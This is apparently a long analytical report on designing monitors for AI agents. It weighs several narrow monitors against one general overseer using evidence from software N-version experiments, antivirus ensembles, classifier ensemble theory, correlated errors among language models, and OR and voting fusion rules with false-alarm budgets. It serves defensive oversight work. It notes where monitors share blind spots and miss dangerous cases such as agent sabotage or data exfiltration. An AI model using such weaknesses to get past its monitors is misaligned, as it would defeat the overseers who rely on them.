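| 6,387 | 100 | 63.87 |
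| 28,928 | 2,400 | 12.05 |

Here the advantage of voting tends to shrink as the versions become more reliable. In the three easiest conditions, the voting systems failed on 17 or 18 inputs in a million regardless of how often the single versions failed, which suggests that the versions share some mistakes that voting can't remove.

Neither experiment was a proper test of Hatton's assumption, as Littlewood and colleagues admitted. Removing the worst versions requires knowing which ones they are. The NASA data compare the same programs in easier and harder conditions, rather than better programs with worse ones. Still, the two trends run in opposite directions, and the researchers' preliminary modelling allowed for either trend.

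More testing can lower or raise v. Suppose each of three programs fails on 1,000 inputs in a million: 900 that only it gets wrong and 100 that all three get wrong. Voting removes the 900, so v is 10 (1,000/100). If more testing removes 800 of each program's own failures, a single program fails on 200 inputs and the voting system still fails on 100, so v drops to 2. If the testing instead removes 90 of the shared failures, v rises to 91 (910/10). A developer can't tell in advance which kind of failure the next round of work will remove, so they have to measure the shared failures again to find out whether three programs still beat one.

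*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) gives a reason to agree with Hatton when programs are small and well made. If each program has a probability p of containing no faults, at least two of three are faultless with probability p²(3 − 2p). At p = 0.5 this is also 0.5, so voting gains nothing. At p = 0.9, the risk of not having a faultless majority is 2.8%, compared with a 10% risk that a single program is faulty. At p = 0.99, the single program's risk is more than thirty times higher. But Bishop points out that a single program could also benefit if it received the same resources for testing and analysis.

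This reasoning doesn't apply to monitors of AI agents, because none is close to faultless. Majority voting also helps little when detectors miss many cases. Three monitors that each miss 20% of dangerous cases, with unrelated errors, would miss 10.4% under a majority vote, so v is only about 2. If any one of them can raise the alarm, they miss 0.8%, and v is 25. Hatton's argument is therefore much more promising for monitors that can each raise an alarm alone, if the operator can handle the extra false alarms.

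Building several versions of a monitor also protects against a bad one. Popov and colleagues note that a pair in which either program can act alone is never worse than its better member, however dependent their failures are. If one monitoring project in ten produces a poor monitor, independently of the others, only one pair in a hundred will consist of two poor monitors. A developer with good test cases needs this protection less, since it can find and discard the poor monitor. The protection is most useful for hazards such as sabotage by AI agents, for which real test cases are scarce.

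### Ten antivirus engines against one

An antivirus engine is much more like an AI monitor than a missile-interceptor program is, because it inspects a file and decides whether it is malicious. Many companies build antivirus engines, so researchers can compare a group of ordinary detectors with the best single one.

*CloudAV* (Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian, 2008) describes a system built on this principle that ran on a university network for more than six months. A small program on each computer sends any new executable file to a central service, where ten antivirus engines examine it and two behavioural engines run it in an isolated environment and record what it does. In a test on 7,220 pieces of malware collected over a year, the ten antivirus engines together detected 98%, compared with 83% for one engine on average.

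The gap was wider for new malware, because antivirus engines depend heavily on signatures, which are patterns that identify known malicious files, and vendors need time to write them. Against malware one day old, the average engine detected 52% and all ten together 88%. For malware up to a week old, the table compares the share that got past every engine in a group with the share that would have done so if the engines' misses were unrelated. The last column follows from the ten engines' individual detection rates:

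| Engines, any of which can raise the alarm | Missed by all of them | Expected if misses were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 40.4% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 16% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6% |
| 5 | 9.5% | about 1% |
| 10 | 5.6% | less than 0.01% |

The first few additions help a great deal, even though the engines miss many of the same files. On average, a second engine catches 45% of what the first one missed, and a third catches 32% of what is left. The tenth catches only about 7% of what the other nine missed. Improving the first engine is therefore a better use of the money than buying a second only if it removes more than 45% of the first engine's misses at the same cost, with no more false alarms than the second engine would add. After nine engines, an improvement that removed about 7% of the remaining misses would do as well as adding a tenth.

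For an operator who can buy the best engine, the relevant comparison is between that engine and a group of ordinary ones. Three ordinary engines usually beat one good one here. Kaspersky's engine did best on new malware, and detected 78.6% of the week-old samples. The average pair detected 77.6% and the average group of three detected 84.8%. The worst group of three detected only 69.1%, so an operator who picked three weak engines would have done better with Kaspersky alone. Kaspersky also beat the average pair and lost to the average three on malware up to one month and up to three months old.

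Oberheide and colleagues came closest to testing Hatton's argument at a fixed price with a group of four engines that they could use without paying for a licence. Together, the four detected 88% of week-old malware, more than any single engine, paid or free. The comparison favours the group, because one of the four was BitDefender, which detected almost as much new malware as Kaspersky, and a company would probably have needed licences to use the free engines commercially.

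How much a weak detector adds depends heavily on the detector it is combined with. The free engine ClamAV detected under half of the week-old malware. Adding it to Avast, another weak engine, raised coverage by 24.6%, but adding it to Kaspersky, a stronger one, raised coverage by only 2.3%. A company that already has a strong general overseer should expect a gain closer to 2.3% from adding a weak monitor, unless that monitor sees evidence the overseer doesn't.

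### Thirty-two engines on the same malware

In *Diversity for Security* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues studied a much larger group of engines on 1,599 malware samples. The samples came from honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to attract attacks. VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through many vendors' products, checked each sample against 32 engines every day for up to 30 days, giving up to 47,970 tests per engine. The researchers dropped the six worst engines, which had each missed the malware in more than 10% of their tests, so they wouldn't make diversity look better than it is.

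None of the other 26 engines detected every sample on every day. But about a quarter of all possible pairs did, as did just over half of the groups of three and every group of 15. The returns diminished quickly, since 99% of groups of eight already had a perfect record. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2012), in *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security*, added results for majority voting:

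| System | Share with a perfect record | Share that missed at least 0.1% of tests |
|---|---|---|
| One engine | 0% | 88% |
| Two engines, any alarm counts | 25% | 40% |
| Three engines, any alarm counts | 52% | 12% |
| Three engines, majority vote | 5% | 73% |
| Five engines, any alarm counts | 87% | 0.7% |
| Five engines, majority vote | 5% | 64% |

The best single engine missed only 0.027% of its tests, so at least 40% of the pairs did worse than that engine, as did at least 73% of the groups of three that voted. A buyer who knew which engine was best would have had little reason to replace it with two or three chosen at random. But a group that includes the best engine, and raises an alarm whenever any member does, can't miss more than that engine would alone.

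Bishop and colleagues also asked Hatton's question about detectors. They removed the worst engines one at a time to see whether diversity still helped. Single engines missed about ten times as many tests as pairs, and about five times as many as groups of three with a majority vote. Both ratios stayed roughly constant while the researchers removed the eleven worst engines. Over the next nine removals, the ratio for pairs grew, at one point passing 100, while the ratio for majority voting stayed at about five. Among the last few engines, neither pairs nor voting groups missed anything.

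So for these detectors, the gain held or grew as their quality improved, contrary to the trend in the NASA data. But the hardest malware samples still got past at least half of the ten best engines.

This result may not generalise, because the study covers only one class of malware and only the part of each product that uses signatures. VirusTotal passes the samples it receives to all the vendors, so they were updating their engines from a common source during the 30 days. This may be one reason the engines missed so much less than those in CloudAV did on new malware. Some of the 1,599 samples may also be near-copies of others, because malware that rewrites itself as it spreads counts as a new sample each time.

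The daily tests did show a benefit of running several engines that a single day's test would have missed. Vendors wrote signatures for the same malware at different times, so a computer protected by several engines is exposed only until the fastest vendor adds one. In the CloudAV data, McAfee took an average of 48 days to add a signature for new malware, counting only the 71% it eventually covered. Monitors that read an AI agent's transcript don't rely on signatures, but developers still have to update them when new kinds of misbehaviour appear, and different teams may do so at different speeds.

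An operator with only one engine can recover some of this benefit by keeping old files and scanning them again after each update. This reveals which computers are already infected, but too late to prevent the infection. Spending money on storage and repeated scans can therefore be a reasonable alternative to buying a second engine.

### What tests on malware leave out

Every file in Bishop and colleagues' study was malicious, and so was every file used to calculate CloudAV's 98%, so an engine that flagged everything would have had a perfect score on both. Such a test is also bound to favour larger groups when any one engine can raise the alarm. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure false alarms. They considered adding harmless files, but critics could easily have objected that the chosen files weren't representative.

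Oberheide and colleagues looked at the problem on a small scale. They collected 12 harmless files that at least one engine had flagged, including printer drivers, password-recovery tools and self-extracting archives. They then raised the number of engines that had to agree before the system blocked a file:

| Engines that must agree | Malware detected | Harmless files still blocked, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
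| 1 | 97.7% | 12 |
| 2 | 96.3% | 5 |
| 3 | 95.2% | 2 |
| 4 | 93.9% | 0 |

Requiring four engines to agree removed all 12 false alarms and still caught far more malware than the average engine did. This is encouraging, but it doesn't give a false-alarm rate, because nobody counted the harmless files that the engines passed correctly. With only 12 files, as many as 22% of such false alarms could still survive a threshold of four.

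Some false alarms also remain because several engines raise them. During the trial, several engines flagged PsExec, a legitimate tool for running commands on another computer. The researchers dismissed the alarm only after checking who had used the tool (a known network administrator) and what it had done. Different monitors of AI agents will probably also raise the same false alarms, since many legitimate tasks in security or system administration look dangerous to anyone who doesn't know their purpose.

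The other remedy in CloudAV is a whitelist. When an engine wrongly blocks a file, a local administrator can add it to a list of approved files within minutes, whereas a vendor might take weeks to correct the engine. This works because the same files turn up repeatedly. In one month, a sample of 50 machines launched programs about 615,000 times, but these were only 1,300 distinct programs.

That repetition also makes ten engines affordable. The service stored and reused each verdict, so it needed to run the engines for only about 0.2% of launches. An AI agent's transcripts rarely repeat exactly. An operator can approve a recurring type of action, such as a nightly backup to a known server, but a monitor still has to read each new transcript, and ten monitors that read everything cost roughly ten times as much to run as one of the same size.

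### The cost of keeping many detectors working

Adding an engine to CloudAV took an average of only 42 lines of code because the vendors did the difficult work of finding new malware, writing signatures and correcting mistakes, and spread the cost over all their customers. A company that builds its own monitors for AI agents has to pay for all of that work itself.

Each monitor needs a set of dangerous cases to test it on. With 200 cases per hazard, a measured detection rate of 80% has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points, and twenty hazards would require 4,000 cases. A developer who wants to know whether a general overseer detects all twenty hazards also needs the same 4,000 cases, because an overseer with a high average detection rate could still miss one hazard almost every time. Every monitor can run on the same harmless transcripts.

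Twenty monitors have twenty thresholds, and changing any of them affects how much of the alarm budget is left for the rest. Each monitor also needs retesting whenever its developer changes it or the agent it watches moves to a new model. Model changes affect activation probes most, because a new model has different internal states, and a probe trained on the old ones will generally need retraining.

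Updates can also make a detector worse. Bishop and colleagues found many cases of an antivirus engine detecting a piece of malware one day and missing it on a later day, possibly because the vendor had deleted a signature. If each of twenty monitors has a 5% chance of losing some ability in an update, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them does (1 − 0.95²⁰). A single overseer with the same 5% chance gets worse far less often, but it may then get worse at detecting all twenty hazards at once.

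Monitors can get worse or stop running, as Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did on its contractor platforms, so each one needs an owner who tests it regularly, keeps its definition of the hazard up to date, and decides when to retire it. An owner with ten monitors may have only a few hours a month for each, while the same money could fund a full-time team for a general overseer.

A developer can avoid much of this work by running one language model twenty times, each time with a different written policy. The developer then has only one model to update, and replacing it with a stronger one may improve all twenty monitors. But each policy still needs its own tests and threshold, and the monitors share the model's blind spots.

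## Diversity among trained classifiers and language models

Most monitors of AI agents are trained models, so a developer can easily make a second one by changing the prompt, the training data or the underlying model. The third premise holds for such monitors only if these changes alter which cases they miss. Machine-learning researchers have studied this question since the early 1990s. They call a group of models that produce a joint output an ensemble.

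### Averages and votes

For models that output a number, the benefit of disagreement has an exact formula. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, showed that if an ensemble averages its members' outputs, then

ensemble's squared error = members' average squared error − members' average squared distance from the ensemble's output.

Suppose the correct suspicion score for a transcript is 6, and three monitors give it 4, 7 and 10. Their squared errors are 4, 1 and 16, which average 7. The ensemble outputs the mean score, 7, and the members' squared distances from it are 9, 0 and 9, which average 6. The ensemble's squared error is the first average minus the second, 7 − 6 = 1. Calculating it directly from the ensemble's score and the correct score gives the same result, (7 − 6)² = 1.

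For the proof, let f be the correct value, V the ensemble's output and Vᵢ the output of member i. The member's error, f − Vᵢ, equals (f − V) + (V − Vᵢ). Squaring this gives (f − V)², (V − Vᵢ)² and a cross term, 2(f − V)(V − Vᵢ). The cross terms cancel when we average over the members, because the members' deviations from their mean, V, add up to zero.

The second term on the right of the formula can't be negative, so the ensemble is never worse than its average member. It can still be worse than its best member. If the three monitors had scored the transcript 7, 7 and 10, the ensemble's output of 8 would have a squared error of 4, while two of the members would each have a squared error of 1.

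A vote works differently because its result depends only on which label wins, not on the margin. *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) gives an example of three classifiers that each label 18 of 30 objects correctly. Their errors are slightly negatively correlated, so they are more diverse than independent classifiers, yet a majority vote gets only 17 right. All three are right on 7 objects. Disagreement helps the vote on another 10, where two are right and outvote the third, but is wasted on the remaining 13, where only one is right and the other two outvote it. If the objects were dangerous transcripts and any one classifier could raise the alarm, the three together would catch all 30.

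### Predicting an ensemble's accuracy from its diversity

Researchers have proposed many measures of diversity, in the hope of choosing good ensembles without testing every combination. One is the Q statistic, which compares two classifiers on the same cases. If both are right on a cases, only the first on b, only the second on c, and neither on d, then

Q = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc).

Q is 0 on average if the errors are unrelated, positive if the classifiers tend to fail on the same cases, and negative if they tend to fail on different ones. In the earlier example, two monitors each missed 40 of 200 dangerous cases. If they share 30 misses, then a = 150, b = c = 10 and d = 30, so Q is 4,400/4,600, or about 0.96. If they share eight, Q is 0. The ordinary correlation between the errors, which most later studies use, is 0.69 with 30 shared misses and 0 with eight.

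Kuncheva and Whitaker tested Q and nine other measures. They first simulated ensembles in which all members were about equally accurate and all pairs about equally dependent. Every measure correlated strongly with the majority vote's gain over the best member, with rank correlations above 0.93 in absolute value.

The measures did much worse on real data. The researchers built 14,700 ensembles of three simple classifiers to separate benign from malignant breast tumours, giving each classifier different measurements of the tumour. The rank correlation between Q and the gain from voting was only −0.17, and no measure did better than 0.38. For two of the ten measures, less diverse ensembles tended to gain more. Voting gained little over the best classifier in this experiment, which may have made the gain hard to predict by any method.

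In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) extend the decomposition to many other ways of measuring error, splitting an ensemble's expected error into bias, variance and diversity. Diversity reduces the total, but a change that increases it can also increase the other two, so they argue that maximising diversity is the wrong goal. For example, a monitor that gives random scores disagrees with every other monitor but would usually make an ensemble worse. The error can't be split this way when each decision counts as either right or wrong, as an alarm does. The effect of diversity then depends on how the correct labels are distributed.

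### Many models or one better one

For years, researchers commonly trained several neural networks and combined them into an ensemble to improve accuracy. Many also believed that ensembles were better at estimating uncertainty and handling unfamiliar data. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found that a single larger network could match an ensemble in all three respects. An ensemble's performance on unfamiliar data depended strongly on its performance on familiar data, so diversity gave no special protection against unfamiliar data.

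Later work on language models mostly agrees that one good model is hard to beat. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) starts from the fact that a vote or a router can only output an answer that one of its models gave. If all the models are wrong on a share β of questions, no method of choosing among their answers can be right on more than 1 − β of them.

On one hard set of questions, the best of 15 models answered 85% correctly, and 97% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. Choosing the best model for each question would therefore have added 12 percentage points. On an easier set, where perfect choices would have added 4.4 points, Chen tested four routers, which choose a model for each question. The best router captured 9% of that gain, and the worst made the results worse. One router, a language model given a summary of each model's strengths,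 sent every question to the same model.

Researchers can't calculate β from the correlations between pairs of models. For example, three monitors might each miss 100 of 200 cases, with every pair sharing 50 misses. All three might miss the same 50 cases, or there might be no case that all three miss. Chen tested 67 models on a set of competition mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from their pairwise correlations. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, so it is imprecise, but it suggests that an operator who tests monitors only in pairs may underestimate how much gets past all of them.

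Chen concludes that combining models rarely beats using the best one alone on tasks with checkable answers, unless something indicates which model to trust on each question. However, when ensemble members were equally good, combining different models beat combining repeated samples from one model.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that a majority vote can lose correct answers that some of the models give. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3% and the best single model on 90.5%. A group of monitors doesn't lose a minority's correct detections in this way if any one monitor can raise the alarm.

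### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

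Part of the excess agreement probably comes from wrong answers that would seem plausible to anyone. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, by 2 to 8 percentage points. But accurate models tended to agree on wrong answers even when they shared neither a company nor an architecture.

The measure doesn't transfer directly to monitors that answer only "safe" or "dangerous". Two such monitors that both miss a case always give the same wrong answer, so the relevant measure is how often they are wrong on the same case.

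In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested whether programs written by language models fail independently. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 problems in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded solutions that failed basic tests and compared the rest in pairs. On an average problem, about 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would produce. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, the figure was 72%.

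A single program passed every test 88% of the time, and a majority vote among five programs did so 91% of the time. This improvement is 44% of what independent failures would have allowed. The researchers inspected faulty programs by hand and found that even different patterns of failure often had the same cause. The study covers many more problems than the missile-interceptor experiment with coding agents, so it is better evidence that shared mistakes are common in AI-written code. However, its problems came from programming contests, and the researchers left out those that were very easy or very hard for most models.

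Shared errors are a particular concern if a monitor resembles the agent it watches. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) asked nine models to judge answers from 39 others without showing them the correct answers. It measured similarity by how much more two models agree than their accuracy would produce by chance. In the simplest version, two models that are each 90% accurate would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions if their errors were independent (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually match on 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement.

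All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for the models' actual accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. A model monitoring a copy of itself would probably accept some of the copy's mistakes because it would have made them too. The researchers also found that models' mistakes grew more alike as the models became more capable, so choosing a different strong model only partly solves the problem.

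### The effective number of votes in a panel

Several studies from 2026 convert the dependence among model judges into an effective number of votes. The calculation compares how much the average of the judges' errors varies from case to case. For k judges whose errors have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k times that of one judge. For n independent judges it is 1/n times. Setting the two equal gives

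n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven families. On the main task, the models read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had given. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

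| Task | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two sentences, first dataset | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Comparing two sentences, second dataset | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better of two AI answers | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

When all nine judges agreed on an item in the first dataset, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, and people disagreed about them too. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only about 2.7 independent votes.

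A low effective number doesn't prove that a panel is worse than its best member. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel to check labels for online shopping data, 21 combinations of model and prompt had an effective number of only 2.6 but still outperformed every individual judge. The formula measures how much an average varies, so it can't be used to predict how accurate a vote will be. It also doesn't describe a system in which any monitor can raise the alarm, because that system misses only the cases that every monitor misses. On Kohli's first dataset, the best judge was wrong on 282 of 1,000 items, but all nine judges were wrong on only 51.

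Errors seem to be even more strongly correlated among the best models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had language models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three together were worth about 1.4 independent votes. Ten judges made from smaller open models were worth 3.5 independent votes.

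The correlation among frontier judges hardly changed when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, which they measured by the smaller models' errors. The cases that frontier models get wrong are apparently not just the ones that weaker models also get wrong. This counts against the obvious explanation for the correlation, that strong models fail only on the hardest cases and therefore on the same ones, as in the Eckhardt–Lee model.

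### Which differences reduce shared misses

Deliberately varying how monitors are built can help. In *Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, the gain from using three differently built monitors was 2.4 times the gain from using three identical ones.

To decide what to vary, a developer needs to know how much a lower correlation is worth. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use an exact formula. If two monitors have miss rates m₁ and m₂ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of cases that both miss is

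m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

If two monitors each miss 20% of cases and their misses have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% of cases get past both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both miss rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. A developer who trades accuracy for diversity can therefore end up with more shared misses.

The studies report these correlations between errors:

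| What the pair shares or doesn't share | Correlation if shared | Correlation if not | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model family, nine judges | 0.44 | 0.39 | Kohli |
| Model family, 21 judge configurations | 0.53 | 0.34 | *SynthAVE* |
| Model family, activation probes | 0.36 | 0.26 | Gorbett and colleagues |
| Company, frontier judges | 0.40 | 0.42 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Base model, with different training seeds | 0.36 to 0.39 | 0.24 | Hossain and colleagues |

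**Prompts.** Changing the wording of the prompt adds very little diversity. Hossain and colleagues found no difference in correlation between judges that shared a prompt style and judges that didn't. In the programming study, voting among three programs captured 41% of the possible gain when all three came from the same prompt style and 44% when the styles were mixed. Asking all nine of Kohli's judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, raising the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

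These experiments used different wordings of a single question, whereas narrow monitors use different questions. "Did the agent send data out?" may lead a model to evidence that it would overlook when asked about deception. But monitors that use the same model will still all miss anything that model can't recognize.

**Training data.** Gorbett and colleagues trained the two probes in each pair on separate halves of the same dataset instead of on the same examples. This lowered the correlation by 0.04 for one type of probe, left it essentially unchanged for the other, and did not reduce the share of cases that both got wrong. This is a weak test of varied training data because both halves come from one source. Developers of narrow monitors would train each one on a different hazard, but the monitors may still differ less than their names suggest, as with the six deception probes whose scores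 were nearly identical.

**Base models.** Using different models helps more. In the programming study, three programs from one model achieved only 27% of the possible gain from voting, compared with 44% for programs from a mixture of models. *SynthAVE* also found that adding a new model family helped more than adding a new prompt.

But models from different families can still make the same errors. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel all came from different families. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing probes across families consistently lowered the correlation but barely changed the share of false claims that both probes accepted. That share fell from 9.8% to 8.9% for one type of probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% for the other. It rose partly because two of the five families contributed only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average.

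The pairs with the least correlated errors combined a strong model with a weak one. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between frontier judges and small open ones. At these judges' average accuracies, a frontier judge would get 110 of 1,000 cases wrong, and the small judge would be right on 62 of those but wrong on 292 cases that the frontier judge got right. Checking every disagreement would mean reading 354 cases to find 62 of the frontier judge's mistakes, so a weak monitor can catch many of a strong one's misses and still create too much review work to be practical.

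In a test by Gorbett and colleagues, the errors of activation probes on different models were no less correlated than those of the models' text answers. The test used 15 open models and a large set of true and false claims. For each model, the researchers compared its answer when asked whether a claim was true with the verdict of a probe on its activations. Pairs of text answers both accepted 13.3% of false claims, while pairs of probes both accepted 9.1%. This improvement came almost entirely from the probes' greater accuracy. The correlation between errors was 0.28 for probes and 0.25 for text answers.

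So probes on two models are about as dependent on each other as the models' answers are. A developer would more likely pair a probe with a text monitor, and that pair might share fewer errors than two probes do, especially when the text contains no evidence of a lie.

Measuring any of these correlations normally requires cases with known answers, which are scarce for hazards such as sabotage. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this problem by giving two models a pair of opposite claims, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, whichever claim is true. An operator could similarly ask two monitors whether an upload was authorised and, separately, whether it was unauthorised.

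The check finds only errors that lead to contradictions. Depending on the dataset, it found 30% to 78% of the errors that text answers shared, and 5% to 77% of those that probes shared. In most of the remaining cases, at least one of the two models had accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which the check cannot distinguish from a correct verdict.

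## Combining many alarms into one decision

Monitors with unrelated errors are still of little use if reviewers can't keep up with their alarms. The fourth premise in the argument for narrow monitors is that an operator can combine the alarms without overwhelming the reviewers. Whether this is true depends largely on the fusion rule, which turns the outputs of several monitors into one decision.

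Engineers worked out much of the theory of combining alarms for radar, sonar and infrared sensors. The original applications were in military surveillance, where sensors might be far apart and unable to send everything they recorded (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997, *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*). Each sensor sent a summary, often just a yes or a no, to a central processor called the fusion centre.

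### OR, AND and voting

An OR rule flags a transcript if any monitor does, and an AND rule flags it only if all of them do. A k-out-of-n rule flags it if at least k of the n monitors do, so OR is 1-out-of-n, AND is n-out-of-n, and a majority vote among three monitors is 2-out-of-3. Viswanathan and Varshney count 168 possible rules for four sensors and 7,581 for five, even after excluding rules that let an extra alarm cancel a decision to flag. But if the sensors are equally good, make independent errors and use the same threshold, the best rule always has the k-out-of-n form.

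The table below compares these rules for three exfiltration monitors with unrelated errors. Each detects 80% of thefts at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Detection rate if the total false-alarm rate must be 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 80% | 1% | 80% |
| OR | 99.2% | 3% | 96.6% |
| 2-out-of-3 | 89.6% | 0.03% | 99.1% |
| AND | 51.2% | 0.0001% | 97.4% |

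The last column is the fair comparison because every rule in it has the same alarm budget. To calculate it, we need a model of the scores that tells us how detection changes when the operator moves a threshold. A common model assumes that the scores of harmless transcripts follow a bell curve and those of dangerous transcripts follow another of the same width, centred higher. A gap of 3.17 standard deviations between the centres gives the 80% and 1% in the example.

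To stay within the budget, OR needs each monitor to have a false-alarm rate of 0.33%. Voting allows each one 5.9% and AND allows 21.5%, because a false alarm counts only if other monitors flag the same transcript. With these thresholds, voting catches the most. But this advantage depends on the monitors' false alarms being unrelated. If all three monitors flag the same harmless transcripts, requiring agreement removes no false alarms, and the operator can't loosen the thresholds.

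Voting also requires the monitors to look for the same thing. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes a reactor protection system with two to four instruments for each protective function. The system acts when enough of the instruments for one function agree. Requiring the pressure gauges to agree with the coolant-flow gauges would make no sense, because a reactor can be in danger from high pressure while its coolant flows normally.

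The same goes for monitors that cover different hazards. Suppose there are ten monitors, each with an 80% detection rate for its own hazard and a 1% false-alarm rate on everything else. If an agent steals data and does nothing else wrong, only the exfiltration monitor should raise an alarm. A rule that required two alarms would catch about 7% of such thefts, since one of the other nine monitors would have to raise a false alarm too. An AND rule would catch practically none. A set of narrow monitors therefore needs some form of OR rule, even though this produces more false alarms.

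### How false alarms add up

If n monitors each have a false-alarm rate of f and their false alarms are unrelated, a harmless transcript gets past all of them with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The OR rule flags the rest, so its false-alarm rate is

F = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If ten monitors each flag 1% of harmless traffic and their false alarms are independent, together they flag 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, of it. Keeping the total to 1% requires a rate of 1 − 0.99^(1/10), or about 0.1%, for each monitor.

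Tightening the thresholds this much can be expensive. In the bell-curve model, a false-alarm rate of 1% puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the centre of the harmless scores. A rate of 0.1% puts it at 3.09. The dangerous scores are centred at 3.17, so only 53% of them now lie above the threshold, compared with 80% before:

| Monitors | Total false-alarm rate at 1% each | Rate allowed to each for a total of 1% | Each monitor's detection rate at that threshold |
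|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 80% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.5% | 72% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.2% | 61% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% | 53% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 0.05% | 45% |

Real monitors may lose more detections than this. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* lost two-thirds of its detections when its false-alarm rate was cut from 2% to 1%, while the bell-curve model predicts a loss of about a fifth.

False alarms are rarely unrelated, but the total always lies between two limits:

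largest individual rate ≤ F ≤ sum of the individual rates.

Ten monitors that each flag 1% of harmless transcripts will together flag between 1% and 10% of them. The total is 1% if all ten flag the same transcripts and 10% if no two flag the same one. If their alarms are independent, the total is 9.6%, which is near the top of this range, so assuming independence is a cautious way to estimate false alarms. The same assumption is too optimistic for estimating how many dangerous cases all the monitors miss.

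If an operator gives each of ten monitors a tenth of the false-alarm budget, the total can't exceed the budget. But if the monitors' false alarms overlap, part of the budget goes unused. The operator can easily measure how much by running all the monitors on the same ordinary traffic and counting the transcripts that at least one of them flags. Dangerous transcripts are so rare that nearly all of those flagged are false alarms, so the operator can loosen the thresholds until the count reaches the budget.

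Cancer screening presents a similar choice. In *Estimating the Burden of False Positives and Implementation Costs*, Madhavan, Hackshaw and colleagues (2025) modelled two hypothetical additions to ordinary screening for 100,000 American adults. One was a set of ten blood tests for one cancer each, with a detection rate of 87% and a false-alarm rate of 11%. The other was a single test for all ten cancers, with a detection rate of 63% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

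Women would take all ten of the separate tests, and men would take the seven that apply to them. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 69% for women (1 − 0.89¹⁰) and 56% for men (1 − 0.89⁷), which gives the study's average of 62%. The ten tests found 412 cancers, and the single test found 298. But the ten tests also led to 93,289 investigations of people without cancer, compared with 497 for the single test.

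Investigations outnumbered people with false alarms because a person with two false alarms needs two sets of scans. Extra alarms may add less work for reviewers of AI transcripts, since they can check all the alarms on a transcript in one reading. For them, the share of transcripts flagged probably matters more than the number of alarms.

GRAIL, which sells a multi-cancer test, funded the study, and Madhavan and colleagues took the 11% from mammography. The ten tests' lead in cancers found also depends on allowing them far more false alarms than the single test. In the bell-curve model, holding them to the single test's false-alarm rate, a combined 0.5%, would cut their detection rate from 87% to 17% for women and 20% for men.

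### Weighing one alarm against another

OR and voting treat all alarms alike, although some monitors are more reliable than others. A likelihood-ratio test accounts for these differences. It divides the probability of getting a particular set of reports from a dangerous transcript by the probability of getting them from a harmless one, and flags the transcript if the ratio exceeds a threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other rule using the same reports detects more dangerous transcripts at the same false-alarm rate.

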